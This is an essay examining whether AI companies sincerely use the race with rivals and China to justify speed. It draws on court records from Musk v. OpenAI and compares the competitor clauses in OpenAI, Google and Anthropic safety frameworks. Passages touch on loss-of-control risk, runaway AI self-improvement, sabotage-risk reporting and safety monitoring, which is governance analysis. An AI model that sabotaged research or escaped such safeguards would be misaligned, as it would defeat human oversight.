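Relying on copying also limits what China could gain from an American pause. Chinese developers can catch up with existing models by copying them, but to surpass them they would have to do their own research on their own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, a moderate pause is more likely to let Chinese developers catch up than pull ahead. Anthropic considers even a level race dangerous, but that claim differs from the one Amodei called absolutely correct.

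### Whether there is a national race

Some critics say that the Chinese government isn't running this race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He writes that the story comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who spread it stand to gain through investment or permissive rules. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between companies based in the United States. He repeats the point in the title and subtitle of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*.

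Transformer, whose article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives the evidence. China's main AI plan concerns the use of AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has not brought the country's computing power together, as a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic. The article is nevertheless critical of Amodei.)

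Other evidence points towards a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues, who want international limits on AI, cite a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI and robotics. The historian Niall Ferguson starts from the view that there are two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it is a decisive sprint to AGI in which maximum acceleration is the only rational choice.

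The national-lead argument can hold even if China isn't racing, because a Chinese company that follows a few months behind and isn't seeking world domination may still build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The critics' evidence does weaken the claim that China would use an American pause to get ahead. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals has less reason to put all its resources into frontier models as soon as America slows down.

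Even if everyone is hurrying, hurrying may not be the best selfish choice. AI Impacts makes this distinction, and objects that talk of a race serves to justify imposing great costs on other people and giving up on coordination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that a country shouldn't race even for its own sake. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as Grace's arms race. They then lower the payoff when both race, because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone, because victory may not bring domination:

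| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You don't race | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, because in this table racing and holding back now do equally well against a rival that holds back. But racing does better against a rival that races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race if its choice had no effect on the rival's.

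Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for holding back therefore depends on whether doing so makes the rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when you do, then with these payoffs holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the two sides should be arguing about how far China's behaviour depends on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless. They also set aside the possibility that a disaster caused by racing would be worse than the rival's victory, which would strengthen their case considerably.

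There is a little evidence that American choices affect the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

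In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, but at about the same time the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical of cooperation but thought it worth attempting, and that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said that only compelling evidence of a danger to every country could achieve much more, and that people who wanted a pause should produce that evidence first.

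### Export controls

Limits on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest case in which the national argument and a company's interests coincide. Anthropic wants tighter controls to protect democracies. These controls would also hold back Chinese competitors that offer cheap models, and might leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic. Nvidia, which would gain from selling more chips to China, also appeals to the national interest but reaches the opposite conclusion, saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

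This coincidence is a good reason not to take either company's word for it, but it doesn't show which of them is right. Alexander, who has no chips or models to sell, agrees with Anthropic. He cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Under one proposal to allow direct sales, the advantage would fall to about twofold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months, about eighty times as much as he estimates the safety rules would.

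He uses this comparison to test people who say they oppose safety rules because of China. He argues that if they really feared losing the lead, they would care far more about chip controls, yet some of the loudest of them, including David Sacks, want to relax those controls. Sacks has a possible defence, because he thinks America wins if the world runs on American technology, which makes selling chips part of winning. But on that view, a brief delay to the most advanced models also matters less, because the contest is over customers rather than over who reaches superintelligence first.

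The serious objections to the controls are that they may push China to build its own chip industry sooner or to use its chips more efficiently. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thinks the critical period will end by 2030 at the latest. Anthropic says there is little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge America's lead, and Alexander says that Chinese models don't use computing power any more efficiently than American ones. Outsiders can check both claims against chip production and training records, whatever Anthropic stands to gain.

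## Private emails, diaries and testimony made public in court

Leaders who cite China or a reckless rival in public know that legislators, customers and competitors are listening. Their private papers can show whether they gave one another the same reasons. If they did, they were probably sincere, though they may still have been biased, as Moore and colleagues' experiment with agents showed sincere people can be. Private letters can also be written to persuade, as when a founder writes to a possible funder.

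Musk v. OpenAI made many private documents public. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business that enriched them. OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed to a for-profit structure and now wanted to hurt a competitor of his company xAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court filings and others that OpenAI chose to publish.

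### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, about seven months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He added that the project would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

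Here Altman makes most of the "better us" argument in private. It matches his blog posts of that year, which fits better with his believing the argument than with his using it as a pretext. But he was also pitching to a rich man whose help he wanted. His only argument for another laboratory was that its founders would not be Google. He didn't ask whether it would speed up the race, or explain why they would be more careful than Google.

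In his follow-up on 24 June, Altman called safety "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern the technology. Where it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". He saw that money could distort the researchers' judgement, and planned to pay them partly in Y Combinator shares, whose value wouldn't depend on what they built. OpenAI gave up that protection in 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm and offered employees a stake in the company's own success.

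In the same email, Altman wanted to hold back a planned letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter by then. This may have been a sensible way to win support for rules, but it also made the call for rules part of the laboratory's publicity.

The founders were less candid about openness. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might increase the danger. Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". This is closer to a pretext than anything in Altman's emails, because the founders had been presenting openness as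 a public benefit. They didn't hide all their thinking, though. In March Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that the laboratory might later withhold a dangerous technology, but he didn't mention recruitment.

In an email on 19 February 2016, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Three days later, when Brockman asked how much to pay new researchers, Musk told him to go higher. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Overestimating competitors may be prudent for a start-up that needs to work hard, but in an argument about safety it makes every delay look more dangerous than it is. Musk seems to have been sincere about DeepMind, but he was also telling his colleagues to err towards overestimating how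 fast it was moving.

### Who would rule through AI

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. They were already discussing a for-profit structure on 21 July, when Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit in 2018, and then to a government project at an unknown date. Fear of Chinese theft is a good reason for better security, and perhaps for government involvement, but a much weaker reason to bring in investors. The founders were citing a foreign threat in support of a change they already favoured for other reasons.

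They then had to settle who would be in charge. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, sent him notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their one non-negotiable demand was an agreement that no single person would have "absolute control of AGI". Zilis also thought they might be satisfied with stakes somewhat above a tenth of Musk's. Musk found this "very annoying" and said they should go and start a company. By 13 September he was negotiating again. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He added that he would be comfortable with a quarter of the votes.

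A week later, on 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They had nearly made a final commitment the day before, but had realized they were making a mistake. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

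Brockman and Sutskever also explained why they hadn't objected sooner. They had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years "drive our decisions", and had reasoned that "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Of all the documents in the case, this one best fits the view that interests shape sincere beliefs. They did think that one person's control of AI would be a catastrophe, but they didn't apply that belief to a deal that would make them rich until they were about to sign it. Confessing this may have helped them in the negotiation by softening their criticism, but it also meant admitting a failing to the two people whose trust they most needed.

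They told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that this was six years before the board tried to remove him. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

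OpenAI's founders agreed in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, but in 2017 they could not decide which of them it was safe to put in charge.

Musk's proposal the following winter linked safety to control in a similar way. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suggested to him that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Karpathy expected OpenAI's help with self-driving cars to raise Tesla's market value. He also warned that a laboratory that couldn't compete but kept publishing its research might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Sutskever and Brockman, saying that only Tesla could hope to rival Google, and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero. The plan would have put OpenAI under a company he ran. Musk called Karpathy "exactly right",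 but he concluded that the work should move to Tesla rather than stop.

### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept private notes throughout these negotiations, and Musk's lawyers obtained them. They are better evidence of motive than the emails, since he apparently wrote them only for himself. In September 2017, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Tom's Hardware gives more of the entry, in which he worries about who would control AI and asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would choose. Within a sentence or two, he turns to his wish for wealth and asks what would take him to $1 billion financially.

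Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Zilis passed on an assurance of that kind on 22 September. If Atkins means that assurance, Brockman was asking how he could reach $1 billion shortly after admitting that money was distorting his judgement. That would be consistent with the mock-lawsuit experiments, in which warning people about self-serving bias had no effect.

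His notes of 6 November are harder to interpret. He and Sutskever had concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about how to conceal a plan. OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk was demanding a formal commitment, with extra board seats for himself, and that Brockman was explaining why he couldn't honestly give one.

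OpenAI's explanation fits that sentence well but is less convincing for another, in which Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says Brockman was worried about what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms and later broke them, which they never did. Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, which is not something a cynic would usually write to himself. But Fortune reports that around the same time, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions".

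Brockman sounded more high-minded when writing to Musk, a funder, than he did in his diary. On 31 January 2018, less than three months after the breakfast with Sutskever, he told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a non-profit. He did also mention investors' "very large appetite" and a new fundraising structure that Altman was working on. The same email contains the strongest statement against racing in the whole collection: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman said OpenAI would not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He may well have meant it, but he was also asking Musk to support a major expansion.

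Brockman later acknowledged that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation, but one that "definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. He therefore had a large financial incentive to think the world was safer with OpenAI in front, whether or not he was right.

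A diary can give a distorted picture of its writer's views, because people write in one when they are angry, tired or trying out an idea they will drop the next day. Cohen stresses in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman wrote these entries during a stressful period. One line about a billion dollars can't show how often he thought about money or how much it mattered to him.

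### Sutskever under oath

Unlike people writing private papers, witnesses answer hostile lawyers years after the events and have had time to rearrange their memories, but they face penalties for lying. Sutskever gave pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025. In the published *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that in 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought they should dismiss Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the board's concerns included Altman's "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune.

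This testimony is relevant to the premise that one's own company is the careful one, because outsiders have to rely on what its leader tells the people who oversee him. It is weaker evidence of why Altman wanted to build AI. Most of Sutskever's material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He hadn't checked it with the others involved, and says he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also supported Altman's return within days, to keep the company from being destroyed.

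Events that weekend happened to test whether "us" meant any careful developer or only one's own company. After the board dismissed Altman, it discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed it. He recalled that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also works at Anthropic, were on a call where the company expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, and the proposal soon fell through. For Anthropic's leaders, the merger would have removed a rival and put people they considered careful in charge of it. It would also have given them control of the leading AI company, so their excitement fits the sincere and self-interested readings equally well. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked him why, he said, "I just didn't want to."

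When asked who would end up in charge of AGI, he said he expected it to be someone very good at handling power, and compared the choice to one "between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there, but worth trying. If he is right, the contest to lead selects for ambition at least as much as for care, which is a problem for every developer's version of the argument. He had conflicting interests of his own: he was running a competitor, held a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

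### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Any harm had to have occurred after a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim.

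The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or why its founders had acted as they did. When the judge sent the case to trial in January, she found that Brockman's notes could be read in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World summarizes her order). She decided only that a jury should hear the evidence. After the verdict, both sides overstated what the jury had decided. Musk said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (both are quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*).

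Musk promised to appeal. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that xAI had appealed to the same court, but in a separate trade secrets case. Even a ruling on the merits would have left the question of motive largely open, because founders can break a promise to a donor when they honestly think safety requires more money, or keep one for selfish reasons.

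### What the lawyers left out

Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, and their cuts sometimes changed the meaning. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller call notes that OpenAI published, he asks how to move from a non-profit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI was selective too. Tom's Hardware notes that its reply to the diary extracts doesn't address the entry about $1 billion. OpenAI's own version of the November notes also has gaps. Some of the frankest exchanges may never have been written down. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk, but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

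The court records also contain very little about particular safety laws, so although they are good evidence of why the founders wanted to build AI, they are poor evidence of why a company later opposed a bill. They come overwhelmingly from OpenAI, because Musk sued it. OpenAI's founders look more conflicted than their competitors partly because their private writing became public. Their emails show how much they feared Hassabis, but the trial produced no comparable record of what Hassabis and his colleagues were writing about them.

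## Clauses about competitors in the companies' own safety policies

The companies' published safety policies allow a fairer comparison than the court records, which came mostly from OpenAI. In these policies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each say what they will do about dangerous models, and each has had to decide what to promise if a competitor is less careful. Executives write the policies for an audience, but the wording is exact, and readers can compare versions.

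### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and to assist, a rival that was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". The typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise was meant to keep the last stage of AGI development from becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI.

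Five years later, in its essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI cited this clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. There is no public record that OpenAI has acted on it. OpenAI's 2023 merger talks with Anthropic followed Altman's dismissal rather than a judgement that Anthropic was close to AGI. The clause is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful, whether it is close to AGI, and whether it will get there first. When the leading companies are only months apart, OpenAI can nearly always say that it is about as close as the rival.

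Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival was missing from the principles the company published in April 2026, though the 2018 charter was still on its website in June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was for nobody to have the ring. Anyone who believes this has a principled reason to drop the promise, since helping one project win would give it that power. But dropping the promise also freed OpenAI from a duty to help a competitor in the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI could clear up the promise's status by saying whether it still holds.

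### Lower safeguards when a rival has none

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its main policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability, one that significantly increases existing risks of such harm, until its safeguards are good enough. For a model with "Critical" capability, one that creates a new kind of threat, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

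The changes listed in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) include a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

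The clause makes the most sense for misuse. A terrorist who can choose among equally capable models will use the least protected one, so strong safeguards on the others do little to stop him. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, where each company's model can cause a disaster by itself. Suppose five companies' models each have an independent 2% chance of causing one. The total risk is about 9.6%, and one company that makes its own model safe lowers it to about 7.8%, even if the other four change nothing. OpenAI's announcement doesn't draw this distinction, although the framework covers AI that improves itself as well as weapons and hacking.

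Google distinguishes, at least in part, between misuse and automated AI research when deciding whether to release a model. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at other public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for releasing a model that could automate AI research. For both risks, however, Google may consider its security for model weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

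Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in that Google treats competitors' models as one factor in its ordinary decisions, whereas OpenAI describes an exceptional change to its requirements, which it would have to announce. Google also argues that some protections will work for society "only if all relevant organizations" provide similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a "collective-action problem", in which each party's effort achieves little unless the others make it too. This argument is good when several companies hold equally dangerous models, but weaker for a company that is ahead, because thieves who want the best model can get it only from that company.

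Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, was the latest in Google DeepMind's list in July. OpenAI's framework may be about to change. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

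There is no public sign that OpenAI used its competitor clause for Astra. It paused some training that month and released the model in early September. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on two judgements that OpenAI's own leaders make: whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and whether the safeguards OpenAI had specified by then were adequate.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

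Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

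Anthropic replaced this pledge on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument, at each level of danger, that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

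The obligation to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, and it applies only to "highly capable" models. In the current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. What Anthropic must then do depends on its rivals:

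| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards appear at least as good as theirs |
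| Neither | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay.

Anthropic therefore promises to use a lead to delay for safety, but may stop delaying once the lead is gone. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does the same out of pure self-interest, choosing as much safety as it can without losing the race. So the promise to delay while ahead is weak evidence that a company is unusually careful, although a real company would also give up some revenue by keeping it.

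Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. By the rough conversion given earlier, its public models were about six weeks ahead of OpenAI's in mid-November. If that isn't a significant lead, Anthropic would have to delay a highly capable model only if every relevant competitor had demonstrably contained the risk. This becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of having done so, the chance that all four had would be about 41%.

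Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that it didn't mention pausing in situations outside the appendix. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it had always been free to pause in those situations, and made this clearer in version 3.1. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no commitment applies. The six-week delay to its next model fits that statement, but Anthropic chose the delay at its own discretion.

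The July edition, version 3.4, seems to be the latest. In it, Anthropic changed the test for a doubled pace of progress, which helps determine when the commitments about competitors apply. Anthropic now says that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace the same, because the aim is to catch runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but the change rules out one way the duty to delay could have arisen.

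METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled in a year, which suggests that the threshold may no longer be far off. But METR measured well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's test covers capabilities in general and uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much as its baseline.

### Anthropic's reasons

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with making it build better safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology. But it gave three reasons why the later stages of the plan no longer worked.

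Anthropic's tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer studies in real laboratories also gave ambiguous results, and more capable models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Governments had also shifted their focus away from safety towards competitiveness. One company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

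Anthropic says it had already recognized in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed. It had since learned that governments were slow and tests were unclear. Unclear tests are normally a reason for more caution, and in practice Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. But it argues that private doubts about a model don't persuade anyone else to act, so a company that stops because of them is likely to stop alone.

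The main defence of the new policy is Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the break-even example, too, slowing down alone could raise the total risk. A conditional pledge can also give rivals a reason to become safer, because Anthropic would match their restraint. They would have no such reason if Anthropic were going to stop anyway. The policy also says that the best remedy is probably for third parties to judge the safety of every relevant developer, which would be a common rule.

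A critic can answer that the duty to delay disappears just when safeguards matter most, when models are dangerous and the race is close. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He nevertheless thinks that breaking a commitment openly shows "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", and Anthropic deserves that credit. But Anthropic's own account of the old policy strengthens the criticism, because if a binding requirement made the company build better safeguards, a weaker one may do so less well. Anthropic hopes that a public roadmap of safety goals will create similar pressure, and it reported in April that it had met two of them, but it can miss these goals without having to stop anything.

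The default when evidence is lacking matters as much as the condition. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Now it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often "will not have enough information" to tell, so uncertainty about rivals now removes a duty that it used to leave in place. By contrast, OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that a rival has changed the risks before it lowers its own safeguards.

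### A procedure for using the argument

Anthropic's policy also sets out how the company must justify going ahead when the whole industry is dangerous. If the company relies partly on the claim that its models add little to the risk others create, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and "encourage appropriate regulatory action". When the claim plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

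These are sensible precautions against motivated reasoning. Executives who must write out a comparison with their rivals will find it harder to rely on a vague sense that their own company is more careful. The duty to report on lobbying is particularly apt, because a company that blames competition for its speed should be asking for rules that bind its competitors too. Staff must also look for weaknesses in the analysis, which resembles the exercise that reduced bias in the mock lawsuits.

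But the precautions depend heavily on insiders. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic could therefore publish a complete report whose argument rests heavily on its rivals' carelessness, and no outsider would have to assess the comparison.

### Conditions written early and conditions written late

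If a company says in advance exactly when a promise will lapse, and the promise later lapses for that reason, observers learn little about its motives, because an honest company and a self-serving one would both use the exception. Observers can focus on whether the condition was really met. But if a company adds the exception when the promise is about to become burdensome, it already knows that it would prefer to be released from the promise.

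Even then, bad faith or bias isn't the only explanation, because people study a promise most closely when they are about to have to keep it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be self-serving or to follow the evidence, and that a self-serving company has an 80% chance of loosening its pledge in such a year. If a company that follows the evidence has a 20% chance of doing the same, then a loosened pledge raises the probability that the company is self-serving to 80%. But if the company that follows the evidence has a 50% chance, because it too is now looking hard at the pledge's problems, the probability rises only to about 62%. These figures are invented, but they show why the timing is grounds for suspicion and not proof.

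OpenAI wrote its clause relatively early. In April 2025 it said that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, though it expected this to change soon. Its August 2026 rewrite looks more suspicious because it began within days of the first warning that the promise to halt might apply. But OpenAI might make the requirements stricter, so a fair judgment has to wait for the new text.

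Anthropic's case is mixed. Anthropic warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Yet it now writes that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and an ordinary reader would have understood the pledge that way. If Anthropic had always meant the pledge to be conditional, it could have put the condition in the pledge itself.

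Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. But two weeks before the change, it had reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The timing of a smaller revision was just as awkward. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded one.

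Across the editions of its policy, Anthropic has added thresholds, regular risk reports and powers for its Trust, while removing the general duty to stop. The additions take staff time and cause some embarrassment, whereas stopping could lose Anthropic its lead. Self-serving reasoning would produce this pattern, because people scrutinize a promise that is hard to keep more closely than an easy one. An honest discovery that reporting works when only one company does it, and that stopping doesn't, would produce the same pattern. Before it declares any model highly capable, Anthropic could make the honest explanation easier to believe by stating how many months count as a significant lead and which competitors it will compare itself with.

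## What the companies did about particular bills

Anthropic's safety policy sometimes requires it to report what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders can check part of that record, and do the same for OpenAI, Google and Meta, by looking at how each company responded to proposed laws. If the "better us than them" argument guided these companies, they would oppose rules that slowed them but not their rivals, and accept rules that bound everyone.

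| Measure | Effect on a developer's speed | Who was bound | What the companies did | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Some delay possible | Developers of the costliest models offered in California | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then leaned in favour; Musk supported it | OpenAI: innovation, federal rules, America's lead. Anthropic: drafting |
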